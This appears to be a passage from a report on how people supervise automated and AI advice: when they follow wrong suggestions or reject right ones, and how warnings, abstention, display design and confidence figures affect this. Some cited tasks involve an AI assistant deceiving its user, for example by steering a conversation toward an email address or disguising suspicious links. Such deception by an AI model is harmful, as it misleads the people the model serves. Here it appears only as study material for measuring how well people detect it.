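A meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of them was better alone. Together they tended to do better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate, which fits the calculations for a useful check. Whether the AI explained its advice made no significant difference to joint performance, as Vicente and Matute (2026) note in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*.

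Three studies from 2026 report separately what people did when the advice was wrong and when it was right. An average loss doesn't show whether people accepted too much wrong advice or rejected too much right advice.

#### Hard questions for lay people

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* gave online workers 122 questions on which the AI, GPT-5-mini, had reported low confidence. The questions included science problems, searches for facts, questions about long texts, and conversations in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. The AI's answer was right on 46 and wrong on 76. Some participants answered alone, and others first saw the AI's two most likely answers with short explanations. The table shows how often people were right.

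| | AI right (46 cases) | AI wrong (76 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| **Without the AI's suggestions** | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| **With the AI's suggestions** | 60.9% | 24.6% |

The suggestions clearly helped when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the difference of five percentage points could be due to chance. Overall, people given suggestions were right 38.3 percent of the time, about the same as the AI alone, at 37.7 percent.

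When the AI was wrong, people adopted a suggestion in 61 percent of cases. This didn't lower their accuracy, partly because it was already low, as they answered only a fifth of these questions correctly without help. The 61 percent also overstates how often they were misled. Participants saw two suggestions, one of which could be right even when the AI's own answer was wrong, and 22 percent of the suggestions they adopted in these cases were correct. They still repeated a wrong suggestion in about 48 percent of their answers to these questions.

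The AI's suggestions helped most when they made an answer easier to check, for example by pointing to the relevant part of a long text. On tedious tasks, people sometimes used a wrong suggestion as a shortcut and missed an answer they would have found by working carefully. They also tended to stick with the first suggestion, even when the second was right.

#### Law students checking debt claims

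Worledge and colleagues found better results with an AI assistant for the Los Angeles court. It checked each debt claim against seven legal requirements and quoted the supporting passages from the case files. Sixty-six law students trained for 80 minutes and then reviewed real claims, some with the assistant and some without. They had up to ten minutes for each case.

Across the seven requirements, the average accuracy was 88 percent for students without the assistant, 93 percent for the assistant alone and 94 percent for students with the assistant. Students with the assistant were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, but this advantage was not statistically significant. The assistant also cut the time students spent on each requirement by about a quarter. Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but followed some that students without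 it would have avoided.

Much of the gain came from fewer false alarms. Students working alone had rejected many valid claims, and the assistant helped them see that the evidence was there. It helped less consistently with defective claims. Students with the assistant found 17 of the 18 claims that asked for the wrong amount, compared with 11 for those without it, but both groups missed three of the six claims with gaps in the record of who had owned the debt. The study included too few defective claims to show reliably how often an assisted reviewer would approve a claim that the court should reject.

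#### Trivia players who answered first

In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), Gor, Sung and colleagues ran trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams and chose from 16 AI systems. For one type of question, each team first agreed on its own answer. It then saw answers from two AI systems, with explanations and confidence scores, and gave a final answer.

The teams' own answers were right 42.8 percent of the time, compared with 59.4 percent for a randomly chosen AI and 81.7 percent for the final answers. When teams started with the right answer, they gave it up for an AI's wrong answer only 1.7 percent of the time. When they started with a wrong answer and an AI had the right one, they failed to adopt it 3.9 percent of the time. By this count, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance, though both were rare.

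The figure for over-reliance is low because it counts only cases where the team had been right. In about half of all cases, teams had no answer or weren't confident in one, and they then adopted an AI's answer 96 percent of the time. The AI was right in 73 percent of these cases, which implies that roughly 13 percent of all final answers were wrong AI answers that teams accepted because they had nothing better. If these cases count too, over-reliance was much more common than under-reliance, although a team with no idea of the answer was usually right to take the AI's.

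Agreement could mislead the teams. When a team's initial answer was wrong and one AI agreed with that answer, the team rejected the other AI's right answer 64.5 percent of the time. When both AI systems gave the same wrong answer, teams gave up a right answer more than 10 percent of the time, compared with 1.7 percent overall.

These three studies are successes to set beside Vaccaro and colleagues' average. The trivia teams did better than the AI systems, the law students did at least as well as their assistant, and the online workers gained from right suggestions without clearly losing from wrong ones. In all three, the AI was more accurate than the people, which is when the earlier experiments had tended to show losses. Three studies can't show that people in general have become better at using AI, especially since the trivia writers designed their questions so that people and AI could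 make up for each other's weaknesses.

### Practice with a failing machine

Letting people see an automated aid fail can make them check it more carefully. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, half of the students saw the aid give one wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Two of these 44 students followed a wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the 44 who had never seen the aid fail.

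The early failure also reduced the students' trust, which took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Throughout the session they checked more thoroughly than the other group, looking at 97.4 percent of the necessary readings compared with 92.0 percent. The session lasted about two hours, so the experiment doesn't show whether one failure during training would still affect an operator a year later.

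The trivia teams learned from repeated failures. On another type of question, an AI teammate could answer without consulting the team, and a wrong answer lost points. One AI, given a clue about a large-headed man with a colourful top hat, answered "Willy Wonka" with 90 percent confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute that AI for the rest of the game. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting AI teammates than they would have by leaving them on, although 73 percent of the decisions to mute came later than was ideal.

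Teams also became better at choosing the right AI system when their two systems disagreed, and their success rate rose from 27 to 75 percent over the tournament. Gor and colleagues argue that this rules out blind deference, which would have kept the rate near 50 percent.

### Warnings about AI error

Warning people takes much less effort than training them. Vicente and Matute tested warnings in three experiments in which people classified images of fictional tissue samples as healthy or diseased. An AI advised them on the first 60 images and repeatedly made the same kind of mistake. They then classified 25 more images without the AI.

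In the first experiment, some people read that the AI was wrong 20 percent of the time and others that it was right 80 percent of the time. The two statements are equivalent, but people who read about the errors followed less of the wrong advice and were less likely to repeat the AI's mistake when they worked alone. In the second experiment, a general warning that AI can be wrong or biased reduced this copying. In the third, however, people who were warned still made more errors than people who had no AI.

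Earlier research on wording is less consistent. In a 2005 experiment, Lacson and colleagues also found that people used a diagnostic aid differently when it was described as "20 percent incorrect" rather than "80 percent correct." Kim and Song found that either figure made people less willing to accept an AI's recommendations than no figure did, but the wording made no difference.

Supervisors who have learned a machine's errors tend to keep making them after the wrong advice has stopped, which leaves them less able to correct the machine.

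A warning can also make people reject more advice without helping them see which advice is wrong. That would do little harm in tasks people can do well alone, but it could do much more on questions like those in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, where people without help were right less often than the AI. A warning may not be enough when people follow wrong advice because they aren't paying enough attention. The students in the life-support simulation had an explicit warning, but 43 percent of those with the aid still followed the wrong diagnosis.

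### Letting the AI abstain

An AI system can also withhold advice when it is likely to be wrong. To study how people respond to this, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had 455 people make eight personal finance decisions. One group received advice every time. The other group received none on two of the middle decisions, and the instructions presented this as a deliberate policy of advising only when it would help. The researchers then compared how often each group switched to the recommended answer in the last two decisions.

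| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| **People who rated their financial skill highly** | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| **Everyone else** | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Abstention made the self-rated experts more willing to accept advice, apparently because it kept their acceptance from declining over the session. Among experts whose first answer was wrong, acceptance fell from 57 to 41 percent when the AI always advised, but did not fall when it sometimes abstained. They also reported less mental effort with abstention. The small fall in acceptance among everyone else was not statistically significant.

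All the advice in this experiment was correct, and the AI abstained at random. The results therefore show that abstention may reduce under-reliance among people who consider themselves experts. They don't show how it affects over-reliance, which could even increase, because people who accept more of the advice they receive may also accept more of the remaining errors.

Suppose the experts' acceptance of wrong advice rose in the same proportion as their acceptance of right advice, from 38.2 to 53.3 percent. Abstention would then reduce the number of errors they follow only if it removed more than

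1 − 38.2 / 53.3 = 28 percent

of the wrong advice. An AI that abstained at random on a quarter of its decisions, as in the experiment, would remove only about 25 percent. The experts would end up following slightly more wrong advice than before.

A system that abstains when its confidence is low should do better than this, provided its confidence tends to be higher when its answers are right. But on the deception tasks in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, so using it to decide when to abstain would have been about the same as abstaining at random.

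When the AI abstains, the hardest cases also go to people, who may do even worse than the AI. Across all 122 low-confidence questions in that study, people working alone were right 28.4 percent of the time and the AI 37.7 percent. Withholding the AI's answers would have lowered accuracy.

### Why the results differ

The harm wrong advice does depends partly on how well people can do the task without it. In the life-support simulation, 93 percent of the students without an aid diagnosed the critical fault correctly, compared with 57 percent of those who received wrong advice. The online workers answered so few of the difficult questions correctly on their own that wrong advice could hardly lower their accuracy. But people who can't do a task alone also have trouble checking advice about it, so a small effect of wrong advice doesn't show that they judged the advice well.

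Expertise gives people better grounds for rejecting wrong advice, but it can also lead them to reject correct advice. Wolczynski and colleagues cite research in which experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, while less experienced ones were more likely to follow incorrect advice. The clinicians in Campagner and colleagues' data also lost more from rejecting correct advice than from accepting wrong advice. Among the trivia teams, skill at answering questions did not predict skill at using AI. One of the strongest teams rejected too much correct advice, and teams of middling skill had the best balance between accepting and rejecting advice.

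People's opinion of their own skill may matter more than their actual skill. In the finance experiment, the effect of abstention depended on how people rated their own financial skill, but not on how accurate their first answers were. A plant that has its most confident operators check the computer may therefore get more rejections without the rejections being right more often.

The effect of the AI's error rate seems to depend on whether people find out about the errors. In the second life-support experiment, having seen the aid fail once before made a significant difference, but whether it had been right 5 or 20 times before it failed did not. Errors are so rare in a very reliable system that many supervisors may never have seen one. Errors can also go unnoticed if nobody learns the outcome, as when a court grants a defective claim and the person being sued never responds.

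How an error appears in the material also affects whether people notice it. The law students could compare the assistant's conclusion with a highlighted passage in the case file. In the deception tasks, what people could detect depended on the kind of deception. When an AI assistant had a hidden aim, people were better than GPT-5-mini at noticing that it was steering the conversation towards someone's email address, while GPT-5-mini was better at noticing suspicious links disguised as teaching material.

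In most of these experiments, the advice was wrong but the evidence needed to correct it was sound, which made checking easier than it often is in a plant. The students in the life-support simulation could always find a correct reading with a click, and the law students had the original documents. None of the three mechanisms explains why an operator whose gauge shares a biased sensor with the computer would accept the wrong recommendation, since that operator would have looked at the evidence, understood it and seen no conflict.

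## Describing the situation or recommending an action

Whether a supervisor can notice a bad input depends partly on what the computer displays. A status display describes the situation, such as "ice on the tail" in an aircraft, and leaves the choice of action to the person. A command display recommends an action, such as "raise the flaps." In an experiment with commercial pilots, both kinds of display helped when they were right and did harm when they were wrong, but wrong commands did more harm than wrong status messages.

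### What a command leaves out

Suppose the computer at the chemical plant can distinguish eight equally likely conditions in reactor 3, and four of them call for a shutdown. If it reports the condition, the operator receives log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information. If it gives only the command "shut down" or "keep running", the operator receives 1 bit, because each command covers four conditions.

The two missing bits would have helped the operator check the advice, because each condition implies certain readings on the other instruments. If the computer reports a blocked coolant pipe, the operator can look at the flow meter, and a normal flow would suggest the report is wrong. The command "shut down" fits a blocked pipe, a failed pump or a leak equally well, so no single reading contradicts it. To check the command, the operator has to diagnose the reactor from the beginning.

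The message in the reactor 3 example was a command, but it also gave a core temperature of 230 °C, which the operator could compare with the gauge. Without that figure, a normal gauge reading would have been little evidence against the command, because the computer might have issued it after detecting a leak.

Status displays also leave out information. The message "Blocked coolant pipe" doesn't show which readings led to the diagnosis, so an operator who checks the flow meter may not know that the diagnosis came from that meter.

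Commands also have advantages. They save the time it takes to work out a response, and they can be right even when the diagnosis is wrong. If the computer mistakes a failed pump for a blocked pipe, and both require a shutdown, the command is still correct. A wrong diagnosis leads to a wrong command when the conditions the computer confuses require different actions.

### The smart icing system

Ice can stall an aircraft's wings or its tailplane, the small horizontal wing at the back that normally holds the nose up. The recoveries are nearly opposite. The pilot should lower the nose and add power after a wing stall, but pull the nose up and retract the flaps after a tailplane stall.

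Pilots often have little information about icing on their aircraft. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) reports a survey of 386 regional airline pilots, 93 percent of whom relied mainly on sight to detect ice. But a pilot can't always see the tail, and the thickness of the ice is a poor guide to its effect on the aircraft.

The smart icing system, a research project at the University of Illinois, used the whole aircraft as an ice sensor. Its computer took measurements such as speed, the angle of the oncoming air, engine power and the force of the air on the movable control surfaces. From these it estimated how the aircraft was responding to its controls and compared the result with how an ice-free aircraft would respond. A neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, then combined all this information into one number for the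 severity of the ice. The system was meant to use that number to control the de-icing equipment and cockpit displays and to set the limits for safe flight.

Bragg and colleagues trained and tested the network on simulated flights. Its error exceeded 1 percent of the difference between a clean aircraft and a typically iced one only 0.31 percent of the time. But they attribute this accuracy mainly to the simulated measurements of force on the control surfaces, which might be better than real ones. They also found that some slow movements of the atmosphere reduce an aircraft's performance in much the same way as ice, so the network could mistake one for the other.

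An error in the severity estimate would carry over into the flight limits. Deters, Dimock and Selig, in *Icing Encounter Flight Simulator* (2006), calculate the minimum safe speed as

V = √(2W / (ρSC)),

where W is the aircraft's weight, ρ is the density of the air, S is the area of the wings and C is the largest lift coefficient the wings can reach with the estimated amount of ice. Suppose that ice has reduced C by 20 percent but the system detects no ice. The true minimum speed is then 1/√0.8 = 1.12 times the calculated one. If the display gives a minimum of 80 knots, the aircraft will stall at about 89, and a pilot flying at 85 knots will appear to have a safe margin.

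Deters and colleagues could not use their simulator to test how pilots would cope with such an error. The neural network was too slow to run in real time, so they gave the displays the true severity of the ice instead of the network's estimate.

### Pilots with right and wrong information

Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested what happens when an icing display is wrong. According to Bragg and colleagues, 27 commercial pilots each flew 20 landing approaches in a moving simulator that reproduced the shaking an iced aircraft can produce. Eight approaches had ice on the wings, eight had ice on the tail, and four had no ice. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that showed how to respond. The displays were right 70 percent of the time.

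Pilots without an aid stalled in 30 percent of cases. The two groups with a display stalled in 18 percent of cases when the information was accurate and 89 percent when it was inaccurate. Pilots did worse with inaccurate information from either display than with no aid. The harm was greater with the command display and when pilots were unfamiliar with the icing condition.

These rates imply that the displays did more harm than good overall. With information that is right 70 percent of the time, the expected stall rate is

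0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 89 = 39 percent,

compared with 30 percent for no aid. The displays would have had to be right about 83 percent of the time to break even. This is only a rough estimate, since the three stall rates may come from different mixtures of icing conditions.

The status display probably did less harm because it left the pilots a decision to make. A pilot who reads "ice on the tail" still has to think about how tail ice affects an aircraft, and may notice that this one is behaving differently. The experiment did not test this explanation directly, and each group had only nine pilots. It does show that a status display offers limited protection. The reported ice location was already a conclusion that could be wrong, and pilots who accepted a wrong location would choose the wrong recovery themselves.

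Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues make an exception for urgent problems such as a stall, where an immediate response may be worth the risk of a wrong one. They favour status displays when there is more time or when a wrong action would have very severe consequences. This advice doesn't settle cases where the decision is urgent and the consequences of a mistake are severe, such as the Patriot crew's decision to fire.

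### Eighteen experiments on the amount of automation

A command display automates more of a task than a status display does. Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014) combined 18 experiments that compared different amounts of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it did more of the work at one of the four stages, from gathering information to carrying out the action, or if it took over a later stage.

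For each experiment, they ranked the systems from least to most automated and calculated how closely the results followed that order. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is +1 if a result rises at every step, −1 if it falls at every step and 0 if there is no overall trend.

| Result | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| **Performance while the automation works** | 16 | +0.51 |
| **Performance after the automation breaks down** | 9 | −0.34 |
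| **Workload** | 12 | −0.24 |
| **Awareness of the situation** | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation tended to improve routine performance and to make people do worse when they suddenly had to work without it. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. More automation also reduced workload, but this effect was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance.

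Performance after a breakdown seemed to start getting worse when machines went from analysing information to choosing actions. In the six experiments that covered this change, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues recommend keeping people involved in choosing actions if they may have to take over.

The figure of −0.90 is less reliable than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from Manzey's research group. One was the life-support simulation with the engineering students.

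A breakdown also differs from bad advice because an operator whose screen goes blank knows that the computer has stopped helping, while one who receives a wrong command may not know that anything has failed. The meta-analysis counted following wrong advice as a sign of poor awareness, and it included Sarter and Schroeder's experiment only in the average for routine performance. The evidence that commands are worse than descriptions when the input is bad therefore comes more from that one experiment than from the meta-analysis.

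### Do the results apply to professionals?

Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students. Jamieson and Skraaning argued in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018) that the results might not apply to complex work. They looked separately at the four experiments with other participants. More automation improved routine performance in Sarter and Schroeder's experiment, did not change it in two others and worsened it in the fourth. Of the four, only the experiment with air traffic controllers measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no effect.

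In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) reported an experiment with licensed nuclear crews in a full power plant simulator. The crews carried out test procedures by hand or with one of three increasingly automated versions of a computer system. Their situation awareness improved with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The researchers found no effect on workload or on how well the crews dealt with failures.

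Three members of the original team and a colleague replied the same year in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues). They point out that the failure in the experiment was a valve that did not close, while the computer system kept working, so they would not expect more help from the system to make crews worse at dealing with the valve. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, and with eight crews in each condition it might have missed a real effect.

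They also question the measure of awareness, which tested whether operators knew which readings were important. An operator can know that the position of a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The crews' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect, since the crews reported more trouble staying involved when the system was more automated.

The point about the valve is convincing, but it only removes evidence against the lumberjack effect in complex work. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open. Neither side tested what plant crews do when the plant is working normally and a faulty sensor makes the computer recommend the wrong step. Sarter and Schroeder came closest, testing professionals in a realistic simulator.

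Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that the amount of automation has a clear meaning in a real plant. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), they describe how they went back to a 1998 nuclear simulator study and tried to rank its six scenarios by how automated they were. They counted and timed the actions of the controllers, safety devices and automatic programs, but could justify almost any ranking depending on the formula they used. Several airlines had a similar experience with policies based on fixed levels of automation, and later let pilots choose whatever combination of features suited the situation.

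This is a serious problem for a designer deciding how much of a plant to automate. It matters less when the designer is choosing between a status display and a command display, because they can compare two versions of the same screen without rating the whole plant's automation on a scale.

### Tests since 2025

At least one recent experiment supports the laboratory result. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), 204 students had to prevent collisions in simulated air traffic control. For half of them, the computer highlighted pairs of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student decided which needed action. For the other half, the computer changed the aircraft's altitude itself. Both versions missed six of the 30 conflicts. Students with the highlighting version resolved the missed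 conflicts faster.

Judging pairs of aircraft throughout may have kept these students ready to act. But the more automated version acted without asking, so the study did not quite compare a description with a command. The computer also failed by missing conflicts and never recommended a wrong action. The participants were again students.

Generative AI is further from the original experiments. *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (2026) argues that generative AI automates all four stages at once for people with no special training, whereas the classic results come from trained operators doing narrow tasks. It is unknown whether the lumberjack effect becomes weaker, stronger or different under these conditions.

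Many AI decision aids do the whole analysis and ask the user only to agree or disagree. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) criticises a group of such studies for assuming, without asking, that users wanted this. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked users what they wanted before designing an aid for emergency teams that treat injured children. Of 19 physicians, 17 wanted it to recommend treatments, and 15 wanted to see the patient information the computer had used.

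The researchers then tested two displays with 35 clinicians, who decided whether simulated patients needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. One display summarised the findings as they came in and marked the abnormal ones. The other did the same and added recommendations at the end, a quarter of which were wrong. The clinicians also judged some patients without AI. They had about two minutes for each patient.

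The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with the recommendations as without AI, while the summary alone brought no significant improvement. The difference between the two displays was not significant either, so the result does not clearly favour commands. The recommendations can probably explain only part of the gain. Some clinicians chose their final answer before the end of the case report, when no recommendation had yet appeared and the two displays had worked in the same way. These answers were right 64 percent of the time with the display that later showed recommendations, compared with 55 percent with the summary alone and 56 percent without AI.

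The experiment also differs from Sarter and Schroeder's in how much people depended on the advice. The clinicians heard the whole case and had often made up their minds before the computer recommended anything. Whether the recommendation was right or wrong had no significant effect on their accuracy.

### Letting the person decide first

A critiquing system is designed so that the person decides first and the computer then comments on the decision. At reactor 3, the operator might choose to keep the reactor running, and the computer might display a warning that the coolant flow is too low for a core at 180 °C. The operator has already examined the evidence by then, and the comment points to a particular reading to check again.

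The recommendations in Mastrianni and colleagues' study often worked like a critiquing system, though the study was not designed to test one. In 31 cases, a clinician had the right answer when a wrong recommendation appeared, and gave it up in only 2. In 66 cases, a clinician had a wrong answer when the right recommendation appeared, and switched to it in only 15. So advice that came after the clinicians had an answer rarely misled them, but it corrected fewer than a quarter of their mistakes.

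In Lehner and colleagues' example, the person is right 60 percent of the time and the aid 70 percent. Suppose there are two possible answers, the person's and the aid's errors are independent, and the person changes answers as often as these clinicians did. The person is wrong and the aid right in 28 percent of cases, and correcting 23 percent of these adds 6.4 percentage points to the person's accuracy. The person is right and the aid wrong in 18 percent of cases, and switching to the wrong answer in 6 percent of these subtracts 1.2 points. With such stubbornness, the final accuracy is 65 percent, which is better than the person alone but worse than accepting all the aid's advice.

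This fits other studies, reviewed by Mastrianni and colleagues. When people had to make a provisional decision first, they accepted fewer recommendations, right or wrong, and found the systems less useful. But deciding first does not have to make people stubborn. The trivia teams also answered first, and they almost always adopted an AI's right answer when their own was wrong. Those teams often had no answer they were confident in, whereas the clinicians were trained to make the decisions they faced.

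Deciding first can also take time. Swaroop and colleagues found that people under time pressure answered faster, and about as accurately, when they saw the AI's recommendation before making their own decision. In Mastrianni and colleagues' experiment, the recommendations did not measurably slow decisions, probably because the clinicians were already forming a judgement while they listened to the case. An operator who has been watching other parts of the plant would have to start forming a judgement when the alarm sounds.

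Time pressure seems to make people keep whichever answer came first. In an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, people saw the AI's prediction at the start and moved further from wrong predictions when they had more time. In another by Cao and colleagues, people answered before they saw the AI's recommendation and were more willing to change their answers when they had more time. A hurried supervisor may therefore follow a wrong command that appears before they have made a judgment, and ignore a correct warning that appears afterward.

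A critiquing system suits decisions that leave time for review, such as whether to restart a reactor after a shutdown. Even then, the absence of a critique is only weak evidence that the decision is right, because the operator and the computer may be relying on the same biased sensor.

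## Showing sources, confidence and reasons

A supervisor who receives only an instruction has little to check it against. Designers can also show the separate data sources behind it, the computer's level of confidence, an explanation, or a second opinion from another machine. Each addition might help supervisors accept more right advice and less wrong advice, or it might just make them accept more of both. The second effect still raises accuracy if the machine is usually right, but it makes supervisors less likely to catch the machine's mistakes.

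### Photographs and specifications of used cars

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested two of these additions in one experiment. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Each person judged 16 cars from photographs, specifications such as mileage and registration year, and advice from the AI model GPT-5.1. Three car experts had set the right answers without seeing the advice.

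The researchers queried the model three times about each car, first with only the photographs and the price, then with only the specifications and the price, and finally with everything. All participants saw the third answer as the overall recommendation. Half of them also saw the separate verdicts from the photographs and the specifications. Half of each group saw short explanations as well, which made four groups of 60.

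The researchers measured what they call appropriate reliance, the share of decisions in which someone accepted correct advice or rejected wrong advice. With only two possible answers, this is the same as accuracy. The last column of the table shows d′, calculated from the rates in the second and third columns.

| What people saw | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Appropriate reliance | d′ |
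|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Overall recommendation only** | 67.8% | 43.8% | 61.8% | 0.30 |
| **Separate verdicts added** | 72.1% | 36.3% | 63.1% | 0.23 |
| **Explanation added** | 71.8% | 40.0% | 63.9% | 0.32 |
| **Both added** | 77.4% | 35.4% | 66.9% | 0.38 |

People in every group could barely tell right advice from wrong, and the differences in d′ between groups are small enough to be chance. Accuracy rose mainly because people accepted more advice from an AI that was right 75 percent of the time. It rose by about 3 percentage points on average with explanations, which was statistically significant, and by about 2 points with the separate verdicts, which was not.

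The separate verdicts could have done harm if the AI had been less accurate. Averaged over the groups with and without explanations, they raised acceptance of right advice by 4.9 percentage points and lowered rejection of wrong advice by 6.1. If *a* is the share of advice that is right, the verdicts help only when 4.9*a* is greater than 6.1(1 − *a*), so the AI must be right more than about 55 percent of the time.

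Checking the advice was also expensive. Across the whole experiment, people rejected right advice in 20.8 percent of trials and wrong advice in 9.7 percent. Their accuracy was therefore

75 − 20.8 + 9.7 = 63.9 percent,

while someone who accepted everything would have been right 75 percent of the time. Even the group with the most information lost 8 points by overriding the AI. By the condition for a useful check, people had to be more than three times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice, and they were only 1.4 times as likely. (Nobody judged the cars without AI, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would have done alone.)

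Mishra and colleagues also chose the cars so that the AI was right 75 percent of the time whether or not the photographs and the specifications led to the same verdict. Agreement between the two therefore didn't indicate whether the AI was right, but it still changed what people did.

| | Separate verdicts hidden | Separate verdicts shown |
|---|---|---|
| **Verdicts agree: right advice accepted** | 70.8% | 80.0% |
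| **Verdicts agree: wrong advice rejected** | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| **Verdicts disagree: right advice accepted** | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| **Verdicts disagree: wrong advice rejected** | 46.2% | 46.7% |

The researchers had instead expected that seeing a conflict would help people catch errors. People rejected wrong advice somewhat more often when the verdicts disagreed, but they did so even when they couldn't see the disagreement. The cars with conflicting verdicts may have been easier to judge, and only eight cars had wrong advice of each kind.

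Participants understandably found agreement between the two verdicts reassuring, since nobody told them what it meant and they never learned whether their answers were right. But both verdicts came from the same model, which could have made the same mistake twice. Mishra and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Yousif and colleagues in which people treated agreement between dependent sources as independent confirmation, even after the researchers had told them that only independent support should count.

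### When disagreement does signal an error

In many real systems, a conflict between sources is a sign that something may be wrong. The officers in June 1980 rejected the missile warnings partly because the numbers differed between command posts. The experiment shows only that people may respond to agreement without knowing whether it means anything, so it doesn't show that designers should hide separate sources.

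Suppose that the photographs and the specifications each led to the right verdict 80 percent of the time, with independent errors. Both would be right for 64 percent of cars and both wrong for 4 percent, so when they agreed they would be right 94 percent of the time. They would disagree for the other 32 percent of cars, and if the AI couldn't tell which verdict was right, its advice on those cars would be right half the time. A buyer who was right 65 percent of the time without advice could accept it only when the verdicts agreed. That buyer would be right for about 85 percent of cars (64 + 0.65 × 32), compared with 80 percent for a buyer who always accepted the advice.

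The participants would not have achieved this gain with their usual habits. If they had accepted and rejected advice at the same rates as when they could see the separate verdicts, they would have been right about only 71 percent of these cars. Most of the loss would come from rejecting a fifth of the correct advice on which both verdicts agreed.

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, asked 260 people to predict whether someone earned more than 50,000 dollars, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. Each person answered first, then saw advice from one, three or five AI systems. Every system was right 70 percent of the time, but they made partly different mistakes, so their advice was more reliable when the systems all agreed than when they were divided.

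The table shows how often people switched to the majority's answer after first disagreeing with it, for panels of three.

| Task | Unanimous and right | Unanimous and wrong | Split and right | Split and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Income** | 90% | 79% | 46% | 40% |
| **Reoffending** | 54% | 58% | 31% | 25% |
| **Second date** | 59% | 68% | 37% | 35% |

People gave more weight to unanimous panels of AIs, which was sensible. But at a given level of agreement, they switched to wrong answers about as often as to right ones, even though every AI gave an explanation. They seem to have relied on how many AIs agreed and found little in the explanations to help them tell good advice from bad.

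Counting the votes of a panel of AIs was enough to make people slightly more accurate on some tasks. With a panel of three instead of a single AI, accuracy rose from 70.6 to 73.7 percent for income and from 64 to 68 percent for second dates, but did not change significantly for reoffending. Panels of five did no better than a single AI. When the five split three to two, people were no more accurate after the advice than before it.

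So people can use disagreement, at least as a reason to keep their own answer. They ignored it in the car experiment, perhaps because the photographs usually led to the verdict "reasonable", which may have made a conflict seem unimportant. A plant could check its records to see how often the advice was wrong when the sources conflicted, and give operators that number. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, which would avoid the false reassurance. But operators who knew this rule could still take the absence of a conflict as confirmation.

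### What a confidence figure means

A computer's confidence is calibrated if, for example, 90 percent of the advice it gives with 90 percent confidence is right. Calibration alone doesn't make the confidence figure useful. Three computers that are each right 75 percent of the time can illustrate this.

| | Stated confidence | Share that is right |
|---|---|---|
| **Computer A** | 90% for half its advice, 60% for the rest | 90% and 60% |
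| **Computer B** | 75% for all its advice | 75% |
| **Computer C** | 99% for half its advice, 90% for the rest | 90% and 60% |

Suppose an operator working alone is right 70 percent of the time, in easy and hard cases alike. Computer A is perfectly calibrated and reports 90 percent confidence in half the cases and 60 percent in the other half. The operator can accept its advice at 90 percent and decide alone at 60 percent, for an accuracy of (90 + 70) / 2 = 80 percent. Computer B is also perfectly calibrated but always reports 75 percent confidence, so the operator does best by accepting all its advice and being right 75 percent of the time. Computer C is overconfident. An operator who believes its figures will also accept all its advice, but one who has learned from experience that "90 percent" means 60 can decide alone in those cases and reach 80 percent.

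A faulty sensor can lead even a well-calibrated computer to assign high confidence to a wrong conclusion. In the storage tank example, the tank is below its temperature limit, but the sensor is biased. A computer that doesn't account for the bias and has no other information about the temperature calculates a 98 percent chance, from 16 readings, that the tank is above the limit. Another 16 readings would raise the figure to 99.8 percent.

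An ordinary test of calibration could miss this. Suppose the computer has given 1,000 recommendations at 98 percent confidence and 980 were right, so the confidence figure is perfectly calibrated. If the sensor was faulty in 15 of the 20 wrong cases and in none of the others, the advice was right 99.5 percent of the time with a sound sensor and never with a faulty one. The 98 percent figure doesn't help an operator who suspects the sensor. They need information about the sensor itself, such as the date of its last calibration or whether a separate instrument gives the same reading.

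### How people use confidence

A computer can use its confidence to decide which cases to hand over to people, without showing them that confidence. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tried this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Their AI searched the web to check whether sentences written by another AI were accurate. They sampled its verdict 50 times and used the share of usable answers that matched the majority as its confidence. This measure was fairly well calibrated.

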